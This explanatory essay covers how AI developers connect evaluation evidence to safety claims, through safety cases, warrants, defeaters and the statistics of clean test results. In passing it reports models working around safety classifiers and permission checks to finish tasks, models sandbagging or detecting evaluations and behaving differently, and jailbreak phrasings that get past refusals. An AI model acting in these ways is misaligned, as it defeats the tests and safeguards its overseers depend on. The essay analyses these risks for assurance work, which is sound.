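# How AI developers show that their evidence supports claims about a model's safety

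## What developers measure, what they claim, and the gap between

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish conclusions about how dangerous they are. In these tests, called evaluations, the developer gives the model a set of tasks or requests and scores its responses, for instance by counting how many virology questions it answers correctly or how often it refuses to explain how to make a poison. The conclusions go beyond what the scores measure. A board deciding on a release wants to know whether the model will help somebody hurt people next year, but a refusal score measures only how often the model refused one particular list of requests during one week of testing.

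A safety claim is a statement about a model's safety that goes beyond the tests the developer ran. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive statements, such as a model's score on a benchmark, from normative safety claims, such as that the model is safe enough or that its risks are adequately mitigated. The paper also treats a score as a safety claim once the people reporting it use it to argue for a deployment decision.

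Developers can set out such a claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Its illustrative sketch concerns a chatbot open to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The evidence includes evaluation reports and findings from outside red teams, who attack the system on purpose to find its faults. The reader is meant to presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. No evaluation measures that yearly probability, so the safety case depends almost entirely on the argument connecting the evidence to the objective.

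That argument contains statements that a given piece of evidence supports a given safety claim, and how strongly. "Support claim" is a convenient label for these statements. For example, "the model refused every request" is evidence, "the model will not help a poisoner" is a safety claim, and "refusing these requests is a good sign that the model will not help a poisoner" is a support claim, which can be false even when the evidence is accurate. The literature has several names for such statements. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, write about the justification linking a specific claim to a specific piece of evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) uses the term "warrant" and asks institutions to limit their reliance on a claim to what its warrant covers. The closest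 term in safety-case notation is "side-claim", the explicit premise needed for one step of an argument to hold.

### Three kinds of safety claim

A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model can cause it but will not. This division follows Buhl and colleagues. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains an example of each argument. The two are versions of a single language model, which the company released with different restrictions.

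The inability claim concerns new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic sets a threshold, CB-2, which a model crosses if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The company determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it. Its evidence includes an exercise in which experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4, the score that represents a world-leading specialist. A second exercise paired biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop pathogen. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', a result somewhat at odds with Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic acknowledges that generalists largely closed the expertise gap in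 this scenario. It bases its determination on the model's weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgment and few novel ideas, and says it is somewhat uncertain. The claim is about what a weapons team could not do, but the measurements are expert ratings and a plant-disease exercise.

Anthropic no longer relies on the claim that its model is unable to help with weapons that already exist. It treats the model as possibly able to give significant help to someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and claims instead that its safeguards keep the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". These safeguards are classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls, a bug bounty and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic uses claims of this kind to justify releasing models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the cybersecurity and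 biology safeguards on Fable as the reason the company can offer it to all users. Such claims also depend on the safeguards being switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon classifiers had not covered 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Even a good test of how well a classifier catches dangerous requests would not have revealed this.

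A trust claim is about what the model is disposed to do. The risk is misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developer did not intend. When monitoring Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance on tests (sandbagging), no overtly malicious action and no long-running strategic deception. It did find rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, apparently to finish a user's task. The company rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It had rated the risk "very low" before incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made it less certain. One numbered claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more purely a trust claim: "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". It concerns faults that nobody has found, and the overall rating combines it with claims about the models' limited covert capabilities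 and about mitigations.

The balance between the three kinds has shifted as models have improved. In 2024 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, judged that existing models lacked the capabilities needed to pose certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, and that capability evaluations were therefore a sufficient argument. Buhl and colleagues expected developers of more dangerous systems to need arguments from safeguards or trust. Anthropic's position on known weapons is an example of this shift. The shift makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a capability test alone cannot show whether a safeguard will hold or whether a model will behave.

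### 520 requests and no harmful answer

In an invented example, a developer sends a model 520 harmful requests, and a scorer marks none of the answers harmful. The developer concludes that the model is safe to release. AdvBench, a widely cited public set of adversarial prompts, also has 520 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses it as a running example.

The developer observed that one scorer, applying one rule, found nothing harmful in 520 answers. To conclude from this that the model is safe to release, the developer needs at least five assumptions.

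Developers need to run enough tests, because harmful answers may be rare and a short test can miss them by chance. On Kaur's figures, a model that answers harmfully once in a thousand times has about a 59 percent chance of giving no harmful answers to 520 independent requests.

The test also has to measure the right property. The developer counted refusals, but it cares about harm in the world. Kaur distinguishes refusing particular formulations from a robust tendency to avoid harm, and points to published attacks that get past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, in another language, in code or inside a role-play. Tests of ability have a similar problem because they often use proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for activities too dangerous to test directly. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) say that a model that fails the proxy must also be unable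 to do the dangerous activity. If a model could cause the harm without being able to do the proxy task, failing that task gives little evidence that the model is safe.

Test conditions must also resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 queries that real users had typed to chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and under 0.06 against the real queries. Some difference is expected, because adversarial benchmarks are supposed to resemble attacks, not ordinary chat. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, so outsiders have no good way to check whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

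Another assumption is that the model performed as well as it could. Evaluators try to bring out a model's full abilities through prompting, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption may be defensible for misuse, since testers can give themselves advantages that ordinary users lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. They see no current way to defend it for harm a model might cause on its own initiative, because testers would have to elicit something close to the limit of its abilities. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote the 2026 International AI Safety Report as finding that models now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour in response. Such a model might refuse all 520 requests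 because they look like a benchmark.

Finally, the scorer has to be sound. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026), a study of language models that assess safety notices for pilots, reports how often the models' output was unsafe when the input contained no attack. One human reviewer put the rate at 0 percent and the other at 35. A panel of automated judges put it at 6.9 percent under one wording of the question and 13.9 under another. Attacks raised the rate by about 34 percentage points under either wording. The difference between two conditions can evidently stay stable when a change in judging shifts the absolute rates, and a claim of "no harmful answers" is about an absolute rate.

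Even if all five assumptions hold, they show only that the model seldom gives harmful answers to requests of this general type. "Safe to release" also covers dangers that the 520 requests did not test, so the developer needs a reasonably complete list of threats. The developer also needs to decide how much risk is acceptable, which test results cannot determine.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude from a similar list that developers should publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Where the justification fails, they argue, nobody should infer anything about the model beyond the specific tests, and regulators should halt development. Kaur accepts much of the diagnosis but thinks that tests do establish some claims, and that a developer can often calculate which ones before running the tests. The disagreement is partly about stakes, since a weakly supported inference may be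 good enough for deciding what to investigate next but not for releasing a model that could help kill thousands of people.

### From nuclear plants to AI models

Other industries have dealt with this kind of inference for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl and colleagues recount that, at the time, sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly showed safety by following rules about product design. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could follow every rule without thinking hard about how its own system might fail. Safety cases require the company to explain why its system is safe. The practice spread to defence, aerospace and, later, self-driving cars.

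The idea of safety cases spread to the most capable general-purpose AI models in 2024. Clymer and colleagues proposed a framework that year, Buhl and colleagues followed, and AISI started a research programme on safety cases. By then, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written versions of the idea into their policies for future high-capability models.

Researchers disagree about whether the safety case method still works when applied to AI. Lee and colleagues stress the differences between the technologies. Engineers build an aircraft control system to a specification and can list its known ways of failing, whereas developers train a language model and find out afterwards what it can do. Feakins and colleagues put more of the blame on AI researchers, who they say borrowed the name but left out much of the practice. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions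 made throughout its development, not because test planes didn't crash. AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model in which the developer could find nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues also object to a published template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without an argument (the support claim) to connect them.

Older industries do not offer a proven remedy either. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. They also concede that critics say safety cases create false assurance. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI.

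Developers still publish safety claims. Anthropic issues a system card with each model, describing its tests, safeguards and deployment decisions. It also publishes periodic risk reports covering all its models, the first two of which came out in February and August 2026. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that twelve leading companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that many of the claims in these frameworks serve to justify releases. Anthropic's assessments also help it comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outsiders can seldom rerun the tests, because developers withhold prompts, scoring rules and elicitation methods, sometimes for good security reasons. A regulator who reads that a model is "below the threshold" sees the claim and a summary of the evidence, but often has to trust that the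 evidence supports the claim.

Documentation alone does not entitle a developer to say that a result supports a claim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* warns that completing a checklist cannot establish the connection. AISI says that trusting a failed search takes positive arguments that the search was reliable, for example that a red team had the skill and the incentive to succeed. Anthropic's August report lists one such premise as a numbered claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient". Once a developer writes down a support claim, others can ask for evidence of it. For the 520 requests, the developer could send the same requests to a model it knows to be unsafe and check whether the scorer detects the problem. But a good result would count only if the known model resembles the new one in the ways that matter. That is another support claim, and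 it is not obvious when to stop asking for evidence.

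## How an argument step connects evidence to a claim

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave an influential account of how evidence supports a conclusion in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his best-known example, the data are that a man called Harry was born in Bermuda, and the claim is that Harry is a British subject. The step from the data to the claim depends on the general rule that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, which Toulmin called the warrant. The warrant also needs backing, which in this case is the nationality laws of the time. A qualifier such as "presumably" expresses how strongly the claim follows, and a rebuttal names the exceptions, for instance that both of Harry's parents were foreigners.

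The scheme also fits the argument of the developer whose model gave no harmful answers to 520 requests. The data are the scored answers, and the claim is that the model will not help a poisoner. The warrant is that a model that refuses these requests will also refuse a poisoner's. The backing might be a study showing that the requests resemble real ones. The qualifier might be "probably", and the rebuttal "unless the poisoner disguises the request as fiction". In these terms, a support claim is a warrant and its qualifier.

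Toulmin thought that arguments have the same layout in every field, but that the standards for good backing differ. According to McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, that shared layout inspired several of the notations engineers use for safety cases. The standards for backing are harder to carry over to AI. A carmaker can back a safety argument by following an established industry standard. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found no equivalent for the most capable AI models, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

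### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

One of these notations is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and evidence is something like a test report. In CAE, an argument is the rule that connects one claim to the claims or evidence beneath it. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, and Buhl and colleagues point out that the word has different meanings in other notations. A finished CAE safety case looks like a tree, with the main safety claim at the top and evidence at the tips of the branches.

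CAE has five kinds of argument step. The best-known example for AI, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), mainly uses decomposition, substitution and evidence incorporation. It sets out how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because, even without safeguards, it lacks the ability to help attackers.

Decomposition breaks a claim into parts. The template splits cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks, and splits conventional attacks into scenarios that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the scenario Goemans and colleagues work through, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The developer has to show that the model cannot make this person as good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as someone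 with one to three years of professional security experience.

Decomposing a claim works only if the parts cover the whole claim. For claims about risk, the developer must also assume that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. The template records these premises as side-claims. It also allows developers to test only the "easiest" scenarios, those needing the least sophisticated capabilities, on the grounds that a model that fails at these is unlikely to be dangerous in others. This reasoning is plausible for human attackers, but a language model might do badly at tasks novices find easy and well at tasks experts find hard.

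Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. Evaluators can't have a model attack a real power station, so the template replaces "cannot help find weaknesses in infrastructure" with "does not score above a set threshold on these exercises". The exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a test system to find a hidden string of characters. The side-claim is that the exercises and thresholds represent real conditions. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting it with expert judgement and with experiments on how well people of different skill levels do unaided. They also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may be tempted to choose exercises the model does badly on.

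Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to evidence. Near the bottom of the template, a test result and an independent review support the claim that the model did not score above the threshold in a particular test set-up. Barrett and colleagues are willing to give this claim a probability of 1, because it only restates the result. The risky inferences are higher up, where the argument uses a score on exercises to support a claim about infrastructure.

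The developer also has to claim that the evaluators brought out the model's full ability. The template considers two ways this can fail. The evaluators may not try hard enough, or the model may sandbag, meaning it deliberately performs below its ability. Goemans and colleagues assume, without evidence, that there are no other important ways.

### Making each step deductive

An argument step is deductive if its premises guarantee its conclusion, and inductive if they only make it probable. Most steps in existing safety cases are inductive. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) ask safety case authors to make steps deductive wherever possible.

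Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a software test was sound. Its three sub-claims are that the method for judging the results is sound, that the test procedure is sound, and that the engineers tested the right version of the software. These make the conclusion likely, but something else might have gone wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a side-claim that nothing else could have made the test unsound. If all four claims are true, the conclusion must be true.

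An author can make any step deductive by adding the side-claim "if these sub-claims hold, so does the conclusion". This doesn't make the conclusion more certain, but it puts the doubt about the step into a specific sentence, which a reviewer can question and the developer can support with evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an author who cannot yet complete a step should insert a side-claim amounting to "something missing here", as a reminder of the gap.

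A side-claim in the cyber template illustrates the benefit by helping readers find a possible gap in the argument. It states that conventional and novel attacks together cover every possible attack. Goemans and colleagues say this is true by logic and needs no evidence, because the two are opposites. But they define conventional attacks as using techniques that defenders understand well and currently observe, and novel attacks as using speculative AI capabilities for methods that nobody yet knows. An attack that researchers have described but nobody has carried out seems to fit neither definition. The gap may be easy to close, but a reader would probably have missed it without the side-claim.

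In this approach, uncertainty enters an argument in two places, the side-claims and the points where evidence supports a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby follow a standard called Natural Language Deductivism, in which plausible premises lead to a plausible conclusion, without the certainty of a mathematical proof. Barrett and colleagues add that an argument in deductive form can still be circular or use a word whose meaning changes partway through (equivocation).

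### Offline within seven days

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". Goemans and colleagues had doubted that developers could test for attacks nobody has foreseen, so they proposed that developers watch for such attacks after release and respond to them. Their template attached three kinds of evidence directly to the claim: evidence of adequate monitoring, a policy for revising the safety case when the threat changes, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

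Barrett and colleagues filled in the missing reasoning with hypothetical figures. Their version includes the claims that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and that a novel attack using AI will do no more than $1 billion of damage in that time.

The seven-day claim has three sub-claims, covering detection, revision of the safety case and shutdown. Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, and the developer takes the model offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false. That leaves at most five days for the revision. If the developer met all these deadlines but the revised safety case waited two days for a board meeting, the model could go offline on day nine, and the conclusion would be false even though every sub-claim was true. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a side-claim that the activities follow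 one another without delay. The conclusion then follows by two elementary rules of logic. The first joins the three sub-claims into a single "and" statement, and the second draws the conclusion from that statement and the side-claim.

Read literally, the wording counts the shutdown deadline from when the main safety claim becomes false, which could be well before the developer finds out. The argument makes sense only if the deadline is counted from when the developer finds out. This looks like a small case of equivocation, which the argument's deductive form did not prevent.

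The evidence for the shutdown sub-claim is a successful drill of the emergency procedure. The drill supports the sub-claim only when combined with the side-claim that it was representative of real conditions. A drill on a quiet afternoon might show that the staff know how to switch the model off, but it would provide little evidence about whether executives would withdraw a profitable product because of an attack that might turn out to be minor. Goemans and colleagues had already noted that developers have strong incentives against shutting a model down.

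The claim about damage uses substitution. It starts from the premise that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion of losses within seven days of detection. The side-claim must justify extending this to future attacks that use AI. Goemans and colleagues describe novel attacks as ones that do not resemble known attacks, so the developer would have to argue that future novel attacks will still do damage at a similar speed to known ones. Barrett and colleagues do not present any of this as a strong argument, and they point out that it ignores harms other than financial loss.

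### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types by what is being doubted, and each can be illustrated with the seven-day argument.

A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. Attackers have sometimes exploited security weaknesses for long periods before anyone noticed, which is evidence against the claim that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. Barrett and colleagues think this doubt would probably remain after investigation. If the doubt were serious and the developer could not fix it, the whole argument would fail.

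An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. For example, if the report of the shutdown drill left out a failed first attempt, the developer could no longer rely on the report, whether or not the procedure works.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. If the drill went exactly as reported but staff would not follow the procedure under real pressure, the drill would be poor evidence of how a real shutdown would go. Barrett and colleagues describe this doubt as potentially rebutting the side-claim that the drill was representative. Both descriptions are reasonable. Once the author writes the side-claim down, a doubt about the inference becomes a doubt about whether a specific sentence is true, which is a large part of the purpose of Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield and Rushby's original account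 has only two types of defeater, because they count insufficient evidence as undercutting.

The author has to respond to each defeater. They can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the argument so that the doubt no longer applies, or record it as a remaining risk that somebody must knowingly accept. Deciding when the author may stop looking for more defeaters is harder, and this question comes up again with the regress.

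Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to search for defeaters because people who build a case for their own system tend to notice evidence in its favour. They suggest that a separate team could write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. That team has an easier task because a single strong defeater can be enough.

### Evidence that could have come out differently

Bloomfield and Rushby insist that good evidence must discriminate between a claim and its negation. In their example, engineers want to show that a test oracle, the means of deciding whether each test result is correct, is sound. They validated it extensively on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed a little. The oracle would have done just as well on the old version whether or not it could handle the new requirements, so the validation is no evidence that it can.

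AI developers face the same difficulty with automated scorers. A scorer's good results on the previous model's answers do not show that it will recognise harmful answers in a style that model never used. The wording of the evidence also matters. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if nobody counts the failures along the way. "Passed 500 tests in a row, with no other failures" is therefore much less likely to describe an unreliable system than "passed 500 tests".

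Probabilities make the point more precise. Write P(C) for the probability of the claim before seeing the evidence, and P(C|E) for its probability afterwards. A high P(C|E) does not show that the evidence was any good, because P(C) may have been high to begin with. Barrett and colleagues give two measures of how much the evidence contributed:

Keynes(C, E) = log( P(C|E) / P(C) )

Eells(C, E) = P(C|E) − P(C)

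Both are zero when the evidence makes no difference, and negative when it counts against the claim.

Suppose the claim is that a developer would take its model offline within a day in a real emergency, and that a reviewer is already 95 percent confident of this. The developer holds a scheduled drill, and it succeeds. A developer that would act in an emergency has a 98 percent chance of passing such a drill. But the drill is easy, and a developer that would hesitate in an emergency has a 90 percent chance. By Bayes' rule:

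P(C|E) = (0.95 × 0.98) / (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.954

The reviewer can now report being over 95 percent confident after a successful drill, but had almost all of that confidence before the drill. The table compares this drill with an unannounced one that a hesitant developer would pass only 20 percent of the time. All the figures are invented, and the Keynes column uses natural logarithms.

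| Drill | P(C) before | Chance of passing if C is true | Chance of passing if C is false | P(C) after | Eells | Keynes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.954 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Unannounced | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.989 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| Unannounced | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.831 | 0.331 | 0.507 |

The last row has the lowest final probability and by far the highest scores, because the drill changed the reviewer's mind. A weakness of both measures is that a low score can mean either that the evidence was poor or that the reviewer already believed the claim. The unannounced drill is the same test in both rows, but it scores much lower with the confident reviewer, who had only five percentage points left to gain.

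Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to compare the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. They think people find these probabilities easier to estimate, and the comparison depends only on the drill, not on what the reviewer believed beforehand. The two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.90 for the scheduled drill, and 0.98 and 0.20 for the unannounced one. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a measure from Kemeny and Oppenheim that divides the difference between the two probabilities by their sum, which gives about 0.04 for the scheduled drill and about 0.66 for the unannounced one.

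A second piece of evidence supports a claim most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but expected if the claim were true. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a developer that looks for new attacks both by analysing chat groups on the dark web and by sharing reports with corporate security centres. The security centres add little if they mostly report what the chat groups have already revealed, but if each source often reveals attacks that the other doesn't, having both makes the claim about monitoring considerably stronger.

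Experts have to judge the probabilities, and neither pair of formulas has a threshold score for sufficient evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough ratings such as "low", "medium" and "high". Once the evidence for a claim seems weighty enough, Assurance 2.0 treats the claim as true in the deductive argument. This can hide small doubts about individual claims, which is one reason to estimate confidence in the whole argument separately, as *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) sets out to do.

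### Where to put the reasons for an inference

Side-claims and their evidence make a safety case longer. In 2011 Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed moving them into a separate document in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. They complained that safety-case writers included anything that might bear on safety, which produced rambling arguments with no obvious place to stop and made weak points hard to see.

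One proposal is to split a safety case into two arguments. The safety argument covers only the hazards and how the developer controls them. The confidence argument explains why anyone should believe the safety argument. It attaches to marked points in the safety argument, wherever the author draws an inference, relies on background information or cites evidence. At each point, the author gives reasons to believe the assertion, identifies the remaining gaps in knowledge, and argues that those gaps are tolerable.

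Hawkins and colleagues use a hypothetical insulin pump as their example. The safety argument is that the designers have dealt with hazards such as excess insulin, electric shock and infection. The confidence argument is about whether the list of hazards is complete and whether the design documents describe the real pump. One doubt is that a commercial word processor might have corrupted the documents. Hawkins and colleagues answer that nobody has reported such faults in the software, and that tests on the finished pump would expose the error anyway. That answer seems sensible, but few readers would want it in the middle of the safety argument.

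McGeorge and Glomsrud, who work at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, use a version of the notation in which every inference includes a justification explaining why it is valid in the circumstances. A reader who has good grounds for confidence in the premises and in every justification also has grounds for confidence in the conclusion, so a special confidence argument is unnecessary. They share the worry about clutter, and would limit it by referring to established methods instead of explaining them in full. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly keep the side-claim in the argument and develop the supporting theory, such as a general account of sound testing, outside it.

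Much of this disagreement is about layout, since everyone involved wants the author to give a reason for each inference. Putting the reason inside the step ensures that readers of the safety argument see it. A separate confidence argument is better suited to doubts that affect several steps at once. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether supposedly independent lines of argument share a weakness. In the cyber template, for example, sandbagging could lower a model's scores both on the exercises for finding vulnerabilities and on those for exploiting them. A reviewer who examined each step in isolation might count two reassuring results without noticing that sandbagging could explain both.

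Hawkins and colleagues also accept that people writing large safety cases may not have time to defend every assertion, and would give priority to those that matter most for reducing risk. This is practical, but the writers then need a good reason for thinking that the undefended assertions matter less.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues criticise the cyber template for attaching evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks. They are right about the diagram, although the text beside it explains what each kind of evidence should show. Barrett and colleagues had expanded this part of the template about a year earlier. Their version partly supports the criticism, because the missing reasoning turned out to depend on several doubtful premises. It also suggests that the AI researchers' omission could be repaired with existing methods.

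Some AI researchers now use those methods more widely. Rushby reports that the Arcadia Impact taskforce, a British group, reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked certain dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind had organised the argument as a safety case without following a specific method, and the reviewers restructured it using Assurance 2.0.

Feakins and colleagues also want evidence from the whole life of a system, including decisions about what goes into its training data, and a better diagram would not supply that. Their example covers two hazards, deceptive behaviour and help with weapons, and cites controls for each during development, at release and afterwards. Such evidence would improve the inference as well as the engineering. A model that sandbags can produce a low score on a weapons test, but it cannot change the record of what its developer removed from the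 training data before training began, so the two pieces of evidence are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, similarly expects more from improving the process of building a safety case than from new notations and tools.

Goemans and colleagues had anticipated part of this debate. They called their template a proof of concept, limited it to decisions about deployment, and doubted that methods from other industries would necessarily transfer well to AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues develop that doubt in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026), published two months before the criticism by Feakins and colleagues. They argue that traditional safety-case logic is not enough on its own, partly because developers often have no agreed standard of correct behaviour to test a model against. They think safety cases for AI need statistical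 and inductive reasoning alongside deduction.

Assurance 2.0 can accommodate some of this, since a side-claim can rest on statistical evidence. Frequent updates are harder to accommodate. Lee and colleagues note that a company may build its product on another developer's model, which can change without notice. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a sound test included the sub-claim that the engineers had tested the actual software. One check may settle this for years for an aircraft, because its software stays fixed after certification. For an AI product, an update can make the same sub-claim false without changing the test report or the rest of the argument.

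## How much a clean test result shows

Even if a developer tests the right version of its model and its scorer makes no mistakes, it still has to show that getting no harmful answers to 520 requests supports the claim that the model rarely gives harmful answers. Statisticians worked out long ago how far luck can explain a clean result, and most of what follows is elementary probability.

### The rule of three

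Let p be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to a request of the kind tested. If the requests are independent, the probability of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. A model that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 0.5 percent chance of answering 520 requests without a failure, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high, but much weaker evidence against a rate of 0.1 percent.

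By convention, statisticians draw the line at the failure rate that would produce a clean result 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^520 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057

The developer can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. For a small failure rate p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound for n requests is roughly 3/n, which gives 0.58 percent for 520 requests. This approximation is called the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

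The 95 percent means that a model with a failure rate above 0.57 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing. It is not the probability that the tested model's failure rate is below 0.57 percent. To calculate that probability, the developer also needs to know how plausible different failure rates were before the test.

The bound also covers only the harmful answers that the scorer recognises. If the scorer misses half of them, the bound on the true rate doubles to about 1.1 percent. Even 0.57 percent is not especially reassuring for a popular product, because a model that failed at that rate would give 5,700 harmful answers on a day with a million such requests.

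Kaur wants developers to publish the upper limit alongside the zero, which takes no extra effort. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) proposes a protocol for automated AI evaluation and does this for the protocol's false alarms. It found none in 20 cases and reported an upper limit of 13.9 percent, below the 20 percent it had set in advance as tolerable. Many developers report only the zero. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object that "zero is not a rate". Their examples include a study of deceptive behaviour that found no cases of a certain kind in 2,800 runs. If those runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 935.

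### When the tests are not independent

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent. They can differ in how dangerous they are, as long as the developer draws each one separately and at random from the population of requests that the claim is about. Variations on the same request break the assumption. A model that refuses to explain how to hack a government database will probably refuse a paraphrase too, so the second refusal adds little evidence.

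The AdvBench benchmark contains many such variations. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), its creators wrote 50 harmful requests by hand, then repeatedly showed an uncensored language model five of them and had it write ten more. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45 percent of the prompts were nearly identical to at least one other. Under a looser definition of similarity, only about 11 percent had no close match, compared with nearly 94 percent of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

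In an extreme case, the 520 prompts might form 52 families of ten, and the model might always respond the same way to every prompt in a family. The developer would then, in effect, have run 52 independent tests, and the upper bound would be 5.6 percent instead of 0.57 percent.

Real families are less uniform than this. Survey statisticians handle them with a correction known as the design effect:

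design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. If each family has 25 prompts and the correlation is only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

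Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the rule of three, because the design effect approximates a different quantity, the variance of an average. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate. For 520 prompts in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the rule of three with the effective sample size gives an upper bound of about 1.1 percent, and the beta-binomial model gives about 0.8 percent. Both are higher than the 0.57 percent bound for independent prompts, because a model is more likely to pass every prompt by chance when the prompts are related.

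Measured correlations suggest that this problem is substantial. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) grouped the prompts in four security tests by meaning and found that standard methods overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The paper did not study AdvBench, but the same range would make AdvBench's 520 prompts equivalent to between 93 and 400 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter and agree with users, analysed 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the full set was equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses, and the published error margins were about 2.3 times too narrow. Correcting for this did not change the direction of the audit's main findings. This kind of error matters more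 for a clean safety test, because the claim depends on how low the upper bound is.

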